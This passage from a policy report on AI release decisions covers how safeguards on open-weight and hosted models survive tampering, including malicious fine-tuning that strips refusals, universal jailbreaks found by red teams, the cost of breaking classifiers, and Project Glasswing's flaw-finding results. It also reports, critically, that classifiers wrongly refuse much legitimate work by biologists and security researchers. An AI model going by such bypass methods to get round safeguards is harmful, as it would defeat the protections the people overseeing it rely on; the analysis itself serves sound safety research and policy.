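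The gap probably comes from how developers choose the attacks they test with. Casper and colleagues point out that each method trains the model against a narrow class of tampering, so a test with similar attacks will make the method look stronger than it is. An attacker can try a different kind of attack or change the settings. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds that tests usually check whether a model has stopped giving an answer, but attacks show that the knowledge is still in the weights. It recommends testing against attackers who know which unlearning procedure the developer used. This is realistic for an open-weight model, since an attacker can study the weights for months.

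### Modular training

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A biosecurity laboratory that works on advanced virology would need a separately trained model, at enormous cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

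GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, it uses both its general weights and the virology modules, but the training mostly changes the modules. Virology knowledge therefore collects in these modules, and deleting them after training removes most of that knowledge.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. With the modules deleted, the model did nearly as badly on those subjects as models that had never seen the material, and it resisted malicious retraining about as well. A model treated with an unlearning method called MaxEnt recovered almost all its ability after such retraining. One GRAM training run matched five separately filtered models, and the results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion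 weights.

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. The filter missed the unlabelled virology, so the filtered model learned it in its general weights, while in GRAM much of it still went into the virology module. This could matter in practice because real training data is never perfectly labelled.

A developer could publish the model without its virology module and host the complete version for vetted users. It would have to guard the module closely, because anyone who obtained a leaked copy could add it to the public model and restore the missing ability at once. Anthropic cited this research in its July statement but has not used the method in its own products. Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary and do not yet know how to turn a GRAM model into one that follows instructions. They also note that larger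 models still know more about the deleted subjects than smaller ones do, even though they fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. A large enough model might therefore remain dangerous after the deletion.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and measure what an attacker could then do with the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for OpenAI before it released gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

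They first retrained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost nothing, without harming its general ability. For biology, they trained it further on specialist material while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

In biology, the altered model scored below OpenAI's hosted model o3 on every in-house test but one, where it was a point ahead. It was usually the best of the open-weight models, though often by very little. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it beat DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing by about 3 to 5 points. In cybersecurity, it never beat o3, the only model it was compared with, and neither could complete any of the simulated networks without hints.

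OpenAI used these results to answer two questions it had set itself. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group judged the altered model to be below the company's "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to publish.

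The comparison was not quite fair, because OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model. Training the rivals as thoroughly would have raised their scores and made gpt-oss's contribution look smaller, so this flaw doesn't weaken the case for publishing. But the researchers also had fairly little specialist data, used simple tools, and did not try to restore the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the training text. These limits do weaken the case, because an attacker might have done better.

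The study also shows that a partial filter can have little effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their subject, which may be why their filter worked and OpenAI's didn't.

The cybersecurity result is out of date. Extra training added little in 2025, because the model mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time poorly or stopping too soon. A year later, Z.ai used further training alone to more than triple the number of exploits its model completed. A worst-case test of a current model should therefore include a serious attempt to teach it new skills.

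### What a tampering test should state

A claim that a safeguard "resists tampering" means little without a description of the attacker. The two most detailed studies describe very different ones.

| What the test should state | O'Brien and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's data | 24,453 documents on biology related to threats | Public and private biology material, and 264 hacking challenges |
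| The attacker's skill | Researchers using standard methods | Specialists using OpenAI's best training methods |
| The computing budget | About 17 hours on two H200 chips | Up to millions of dollars |
| The range of modifications | Further training, direct changes to the model's internal activity, and supplied documents | Mainly further training, with web browsing and repeated attempts |
| The effect on general ability | No loss from the safeguard | Little loss from the tampering |

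The last row matters because tampering can damage a model. Hossain and colleagues found that when they set no limit on this damage, some altered models looked harmful on measures of compliance but had lost much of their general ability. A test that counts only refusals would overstate the danger of such a model. The safeguard can also damage the model, and a model that resists tampering because it no longer writes well is of little use.

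Step counts alone are misleading, partly because they depend on how much text each step uses. In *Deep Ignorance*, each step used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens. With one passage per step, the same text would have taken 16 times as many steps, making the safeguard seem 16 times as strong. Casper and colleagues also point out that steps can be very cheap. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours but would have cost only about $140, assuming $4 an hour for each chip.

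The attacker's full bill looks different. Suppose someone spends $50,000 on gathering suitable data, makes 40 attempts at $140 each, and needs 200 hours of skilled work at $90 an hour. The total is

$50,000 + 40 × $140 + 200 × $90 = $73,600.

If the safeguard survived twice as many steps, the bill would rise by $5,600, or less than 8%, whereas it would rise by $50,000 if the data were twice as hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues also expect data to be the main obstacle, and report that their dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. However, this obstacle could disappear as soon as somebody published a good dataset.

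Few developers report testing their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that developers were thoroughly testing what such models could do without safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it to cause harm.

### Removing cyberattack skills without removing defensive ones

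Much of the biology that matters for weapons is specialised, and most people who use a language model will never need it. In cybersecurity, harmful knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and often builds an exploit to prove that the flaw is real.

Some results look encouraging. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to do badly on questions about offensive cybersecurity and well on questions about general computing. It greatly reduced the offensive scores and had little effect on the rest. But a model that still does well on general computing questions, such as those about databases, could have lost the defensive knowledge a security team needs. GRAM's cybersecurity module has a similar limitation, since deleting it removes defensive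 as well as offensive knowledge.

Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether offensive skills can be separated from defensive ones. As they read the evidence, filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole field, but not when it removes a narrower topic. A developer that filtered out all of cybersecurity would therefore remove skills that defenders need, but filtering out only attack techniques might not give lasting protection.

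Skill at attacking software also depends heavily on general programming ability and persistence, which no developer wants to remove. A model trained without any text about exploits might work them out from its knowledge of how programs run, or learn them from practice, as GLM-5.3 did. Removing detailed knowledge of particular targets, such as industrial control systems, seems more realistic than removing the general ability to find and exploit flaws.

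Researchers could test this by training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then asking both to repair one set of software flaws and exploit another. They would then retrain the filtered model as an attacker might and repeat the tests. The filter would be worth using if, even after retraining, the filtered model repaired nearly as many flaws as the unfiltered one and exploited far fewer. If repairs fell along with exploits, developers would do better to control access to cyber abilities than to try to remove them.

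### How much resistance would change a decision

One successful attacker can share the altered model with everyone. The $73,600 in the example would be a serious expense for a lone criminal, but it comes to about $74 each if a thousand people use the model. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable group that might break it and publish the altered model, not just a criminal with a typical budget.

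Return to the developer for whom publishing is worth +10 if the model is safe and −90 if it is dangerous. Suppose this model would certainly be dangerous without its safeguard. The developer should publish only if the chance that somebody breaks the safeguard and shares the result is below 10%. If 20 capable groups try, and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

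1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

For this to fall below 10%, each group's chance would have to be about 0.5% or less. Testing alone can't show that, because even if every test team failed, the developer would need about 570 independent teams to be 95% confident that the chance was that low. The developer also needs a good explanation of why the safeguard works, for example that the knowledge was never in the model and that the data needed to teach it is scarce and closely held.

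The evidence so far suggests different decisions for different test results.

| Result of the tampering test | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| Testers remove the safeguard within days, using public data | Decide as if the safeguard did not exist |
| Removing it takes scarce data and tens of thousands of dollars | Publish only if the unprotected model would add modest risk |
| Independent expert teams with $1 million or more, full knowledge of the safeguard and relevant documents can't raise the model above what people can already download | Publish, even if an unfiltered version would have to stay hosted |

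The $1 million figure comes from the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed, and a regulator worried about hostile governments might choose a higher one. Refusals belong in the first row. Careful filtering in biology may belong in the second, at least for small models. Nobody has yet shown that any safeguard belongs in the third row for a model as capable as Kimi K3.

A safeguard only has to last until another developer publishes an equally capable model without one, or until defenders no longer need the protection. If filtering kept a model from helping with biological weapons for a year and no comparable model appeared in the meantime, health agencies would gain a year to prepare, and everyone else could use the model's other abilities straight away. Tampering tests should therefore report how many weeks each team worked before it succeeded or gave up, as well as what it spent.

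## Whether safeguards work on models the developer hosts

Safeguards rarely survive for long in a downloaded model, but they also fail on hosted models, so a fair comparison has to consider how well hosted safeguards work in practice. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing up to late 2025. The institute's researchers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, meaning a way past the safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful requests. Some took minutes to find and others took hours of expert work.

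### The layers of a hosted system

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe the layers that a developer could put around a hosted model:

1. Identity checks make it hard for someone to open a new account after a ban.
2. An input classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful requests, reads each request and blocks it if necessary.
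3. The main model may refuse the request because of its own training.
4. An output classifier reads the request and the answer together and blocks a harmful answer.
5. The developer suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. A person reviews the worst cases and may report them to the authorities.
6. The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the model and the classifiers to resist them. Clymer and colleagues imagine an update every 24 hours.

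Someone who downloads the model gets only the third layer, and can remove it.

Classifiers have improved quickly. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It judged requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this separation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a classifier that reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. This needed about 50% more computing than the old pair, so they added a less demanding classifier that screens everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first screen is a small calculation on the main model's internal activity. The whole system needs less than a fortieth of the computing that the single classifier did, so a developer has less reason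 to leave some of its models unprotected.

### Four measurements

| Measurement | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak | How far the safeguards hold back a determined attacker | Whoever finds the jailbreak can share it |
| Share of harmful requests answered | How much gets through | The answers may be wrong or too vague to use |
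| Time to detect misuse and repair the weakness | How long attackers can exploit it | Nobody can time misuse that goes unnoticed |
| Share of legitimate requests refused | The cost to honest users | A low average can hide a high rate among specialists |

Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two different jailbreaks. The wide gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers may find others that reduce capability less.

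### Why a low error rate still blocks many honest users

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful requests. Its classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. Each day it blocks

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 harmful requests;
- 0.0005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 5,000 legitimate ones.

About 98% of the requests the classifier blocks are legitimate, even though it blocks only 0.05% of legitimate requests. If it blocked 0.38% of them, it would stop about 38,000 legitimate requests a day, or 400 for every harmful request it stopped.

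Both rates come from Anthropic's own tests. The first classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. The newer system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run. That figure includes any harmful requests it caught, so the rate of false refusals should be slightly lower.

The average rate of false refusals across all traffic doesn't show how often the service refuses the people most likely to be affected. In the example, suppose biologists who study dangerous pathogens send 10,000 of the day's requests and receive half of the 5,000 false refusals. The service then refuses a quarter of their requests. If it also bans any account with three blocked requests, a typical biologist will lose access after about a dozen questions, while most other users will never notice the rule. Security researchers have the same problem,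 and Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model after hosted models misclassified its investigation as an attack. Developers should report false refusals separately for the professions whose work is closest to the forbidden subjects.

### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

Anthropic tested its classifiers by paying people to bypass them. Participants had to find one approach that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

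| System | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| The same idea in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer designs look about twice as strong, but the numbers are small. If the first two systems were equally strong and each query were independent, the second would do at least this well by chance about 25% of the time.

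The final system, with the internal screen, performed best. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a way to get all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. If people find such attacks at a steady average rate, that rate could still be as high as one about every 570 hours (at the 95% confidence level), and a popular service could face that much hostile effort in a day. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. In February 2026, a month after the paper came out, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes hours of human effort a less useful measure of how well a system is protected.

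UK AISI's earlier results show that protection is uneven. Its experts tried to get answers to dangerous biology questions from two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for the second, about 40 times as much effort. These were only two systems, and others released more recently still fell to basic attacks. UK AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect relationship). It attributes the differences mainly to how much work the developer put into its defences.

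Protection also varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have concentrated on biology, where fewer honest users need the blocked answers. In cybersecurity, a strict filter would block much of defenders' work, so a hosted model's safety advantage over an open-weight one is probably smaller.

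*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would pay to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four hosted models tested under identical conditions. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. It estimated that an attacker could break the safeguards on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, and for $24 in the subject where Grok's were weakest. Because an attacker can choose whichever model is cheapest to break, a developer could fairly argue that publishing a model no more capable than Grok 4.5 would add little immediate risk, though Grok's developer can still strengthen the safeguards on its hosted service.

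CAISI used a quicker test when it assessed GLM-5.2. It wrote 30 plainly malicious cyber requests and tried them on each model with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It tested the American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get. GLM-5.2 refused most of the cyber requests, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. This kind of test can find large gaps, but it can't show how well a system would withstand a skilled attacker who invents a new attack.

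Fewer figures exist for detection and repair. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. This shows that monitoring can catch serious misuse, but nobody can say how well it works without knowing how much misuse Anthropic missed or how long the users had been active.

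Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon then found a jailbreak that let people use it to search for software flaws, which reportedly prompted the government's restrictions on 12 June. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide and restored it on 1 July with a new system for blocking jailbreaks. The technical repair may have taken less than the 19 days between the restrictions and the model's return, because that period included talks with the government. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow", said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did, and asked for a shared method of judging how serious a jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, released a first version of such a method for cybersecurity in November, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

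Thorough independent tests of a hosted model require the developer's cooperation, and sometimes a government's, whereas anyone can retest an open-weight model without permission. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that UK AISI would not get access to the two companies' newest models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to wait for an American review. In October, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reported that the British AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

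### From test results to a safety case

If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find, that might deter almost every attacker or almost none. To work out which, a developer can build a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes a case based on inability, where the model can't do the harmful task, from one based on control, where it could but other measures prevent misuse. Clymer and colleagues worked through an example of a control case for an imaginary developer.

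Experts first write a set of requests that represent what an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each member gets and how long it takes. The developer doesn't ban anyone during the test, because constant bans would interrupt the team's search for ways around the safeguards. A separate team works out how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the results.

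Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day, and getting r of them past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. Progress that would take r/Q days with an unprotected model then takes r/Q + E(r) days. Some attackers will give up before they get that far. The developer estimates the risk as

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success,

and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

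Here is an invented case with 100 attackers, in which getting past the safeguards takes three months.

| How long they persist | Attackers | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 30 | 0.5% | 6% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 3% | 20% | 15% |
| Expected successes | | 0.45 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

The unprotected model adds 3.95 successes and the protected one adds 1.35, so the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the added risk. They work well against attackers who give up quickly but poorly against those who persist. If 20 attackers instead of 10 persisted for a year, and only 50 gave up after a month, the protected model would add 2.55 successes, nearly twice as many. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many attackers persist, which red teams cannot measure.

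The developer also has to keep the risk low after release. In the example, it keeps testing and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach its limit. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to pass the limit. They chose the one-month period arbitrarily, and the three-month result depends on the other numbers they put into the simulation.

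Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Its most serious problem is speed. A month may be soon enough if an attacker needs many months of help to grow a virus, but GLM-5.3-Flash built a working browser exploit in eight hours. They leave such fast threats as an open question, so their argument suits biology much better than cybersecurity. Biology also has fewer routes to harm, which makes it easier to write a representative set of requests.

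The argument covers only novices working alone with less than $30,000. The best result on FAR.AI's leaderboard, $14,000, is well within that budget, so it doesn't show that such a person would be priced out. A separate argument is needed for groups with more money and training.

Even so, a developer that writes out the argument has to state how many attackers it expects and how long it expects them to persist. Critics can then change a number they doubt and see whether the conclusion still holds, which they can't do with a claim that a model has robust safeguards.

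### Vetted access

Developers can reduce false refusals by giving vetted users a less restricted model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave trusted organisations Claude Mythos, which the Center for AI Safety describes as the same model without the safeguards. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which was worried about the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government process to become the long-term default.

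In biology, the most developed proposal concerns specialised tools, such as models that design proteins. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter access controls for more dangerous tools. It gives guidance on judging a tool's risk, deciding who counts as a legitimate user and verifying applicants' identities. It also notes that managed access gives the provider a basis for overseeing how people use the tool afterwards.

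Vetting can fail by rejecting legitimate users or by admitting malicious ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 20 are malicious. A check that rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the others would admit two malicious users and turn away 499 legitimate ones. Stricter checks would probably exclude more small firms and independent researchers, who have fewer documents to show.

No developer appears to have published either error rate, but some cases of exclusion are public. In June, everyone lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. In September, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. That restriction excluded clearly legitimate users, including a friendly government's safety testers.

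Leakage to people the developer hasn't approved is harder to detect. An approved employee can share an account or pass on the model's answers, and a criminal can break into an approved company. Because the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can at least close the account. Clymer and colleagues' method for testing bans could be extended to measure how often a developer approves applicants it should reject and rejects applicants it should approve. One team would apply with false identities, while a sample of real hospitals, small security firms and foreign universities would apply honestly. The developer would then publish how many of each group it approved.

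Vetting users also does little if a general-purpose AI agent can give everyone else a good copy of the restricted tool. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents that write software could help people modify biological tools or build harmful ones themselves. UK AISI has tested whether leading agents can re-create published tools from limited information, which is the right thing to measure.

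### Stolen weights

Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends partly on the claim that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That claim no longer holds if someone steals the weights, because the thief can then use the model as freely as if the developer had published it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

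| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

A developer at level 3 can reasonably claim that hosting its model keeps the weights from criminals, but not from a government determined to get them. Amodei worries most about theft by such a government.

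The effect of a theft depends on what the thief does next. In the earlier example of 100 attacks a year, publishing the new model added 30 attacks, and hosting it with safeguards that stopped 60% of them added 12. If there is a 20% chance that someone steals the weights and publishes them halfway through the year, hosting adds an expected

0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (6 + 15) = 13.8 attacks.

Hosting is still much safer than publication in this case. A state that stole the weights might keep them secret. This would lead to fewer ordinary crimes than publication would, but it would give one powerful attacker an unrestricted model that nobody else could monitor.

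Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, doesn't require stealing the weights. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities this way through almost 29 million exchanges. Anthropic could count the exchanges because it can monitor the service Claude runs on, but it evidently didn't stop them early. If someone stole the weights, the developer would have no such record of how they used the model. A red team that tests only the chat service wouldn't notice the theft either, so a developer that relies on hosting for safety should also let outsiders check which security level it has reached.

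## Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers

A developer that hosts a model behind strong safeguards keeps it from many attackers, but also from some defenders. Whether to share it more widely depends partly on which side would gain more. Researchers discuss this in terms of the offence-defence balance, which compares the effort an attack takes with the effort of preventing it.

### The claim and its denial

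The companies behind the July open letter say open models "broaden defensive capability", in a passage quoted by CBS News. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, makes the case more bluntly in Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He points out that attackers already use AI agents and ignore guardrails, and argues that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same tools. The argument needs three premises:

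1. Attackers will get capable models whatever careful developers do.
2. Defenders who have the same models will find most weaknesses first, because there are more of them and they know their own systems.
3. Once defenders find a weakness, they can remove it before anyone exploits it.

Critics mostly dispute the last two. An attacker needs one usable weakness, while a defender has to remove nearly all of them and get the fixes installed. In April the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned that attackers would gain "disproportionate benefit" because companies had not designed their patching routines for so many flaws, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Amodei makes the narrower objection that broad access does not necessarily favour defenders.

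The first premise also leaves out timing. Even if attackers will eventually get a model, a developer can still consider what defenders could do with it before then.

### What decides the balance

**Who adopts first.** A criminal group can try a new open-weight model on the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find hardware, test the model and get approval. In July the security company Sysdig described what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, Forlini reports. In August researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios. These cases show that attackers experiment early, but not that they adopt faster than defenders. Download counts don't help much either. *GLM-5.3* reports 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of GLM-5.3-Flash by 2 September, but nobody knows how many were by defenders.

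A better tool for finding flaws may mainly lengthen the repair queue for defenders who already find more than they can fix. Using AI to find a flaw worth acting on still costs a few thousand dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Somebody then has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and make sure the fix breaks nothing else. In a July survey of more than 80 senior American security leaders, 37% said their biggest barrier to securing the software they depend on was finding more flaws than they could repair. Only 11% planned to spend their next money on more detection.

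**How fast fixes reach users.** The security company SRLabs lists four steps between finding a flaw in open-source software and reducing the risk. The software's maintainers accept the report, add a fix and release a new version, and then the organisations that depend on the software adopt that version. Delay at any step leaves users exposed. Cameras, door controls and building systems are probably the worst case, since their owners often don't know what they have and rarely update it, according to a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*.

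Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on whether a defence exists. Programmers can usually repair a software flaw once they understand it, but biologists may understand exactly how a virus spreads and still have no way to stop it.

### Does the open-source analogy hold?

Supporters of openness often point to open-source software, where many people examine the code and report flaws. This approach depends on conditions that software meets much better than biology does.

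| What the analogy requires | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| The finder can report a weakness to someone able to remove it | Usually, though many maintainers are overloaded | Rarely, because nobody can rewrite people's immune systems |
| The fix removes the weakness | Usually | A vaccine may protect only partly, and the virus may change |
| Copying the fix costs almost nothing | Yes, for devices that update automatically | No, because factories have to make each dose and staff have to give it |
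| Defenders can test the fix quickly | Often within days | Trials take months |

For software, the analogy holds reasonably well as long as maintainers have time to fix the flaws that reviewers report. Open-source projects benefited from extra reviewers partly because many of them could also write fixes. If AI increases the number of reports much faster than the number of fixes, more scrutiny may not make the software safer for some time.

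The analogy mostly fails for biology. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Some defences, such as air filters and protective masks, work against many diseases, even when the pathogen isn't known in advance. But people still have to buy and install them, so publishing a model that helps design dangerous viruses would not bring that protection any sooner.

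People also apply the analogy to the models themselves. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation says that people can fix the vulnerabilities in open models because everyone can see them. But fixing a model's safeguards protects only the people who want the safeguards, as Seger and colleagues argued in 2023.

### What Project Glasswing found and what got fixed

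Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

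Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives much more detail about what happened to the findings from those scans than about the 10,000 or more serious flaws the partners found in the first month.

| Open-source flaws, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
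| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without checking, because the maintainers had asked for them.)

Most of the flaws the model identified were real, but only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic reported had been fixed. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic said it was early in the usual 90-day repair period and was probably missing some patches.

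By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were probably recent, so this doesn't prove that maintainers had stopped catching up. Some of the reported flaws may also not have been real. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

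Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower number in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He compares the 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 possible flaws found by then, which gives about 0.6%, but maintainers had never been told about most of these. As a share of the reported flaws, 217 is about 4%. Anthropic's dashboard and ledger also show different trends. Between early September and early November, the dashboard's count of fixes rose from 421 to 629, while the ledger's rose only from 202 to 217. Until Anthropic explains the difference, the fairest summary is that maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws it reported.

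Sources also disagree about the quality of the findings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still undecided. But the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes few false alarms and some critical flaws, each with a draft patch. Apache based each scan on a description of the attacks that mattered to that project, which may explain the better results. The model also tends to overstate severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the model rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

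Garrity has linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. He thinks this undermines the claim that these flaws were dangerous. It is weak evidence, though, because few exploited flaws is also what one would expect if defenders had reached them first. (VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws and Anthropic sells Claude, so neither is a neutral judge.)

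Organisations that repair their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is far more than the 75 serious open-source flaws patched by then, although the two figures cover different kinds of flaw. Anthropic says this is because a company can repair its own code directly, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. If that is right, paying for more maintainers might protect more people than giving existing ones a stronger model.

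Outsiders can't check how much the commercial partners have repaired in total. Schneier responded to the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic withheld the details so that attackers couldn't use flaws before people had installed the patches. That was a good reason in May, but by November it is weaker for any flaw reported and repaired in the spring.

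### Z.ai's eleven days

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3, but it released the weights on 25 August, three days early. The selected security partners therefore had a head start of eleven days, less than the two weeks that a serious flaw from Glasswing took to patch on average.

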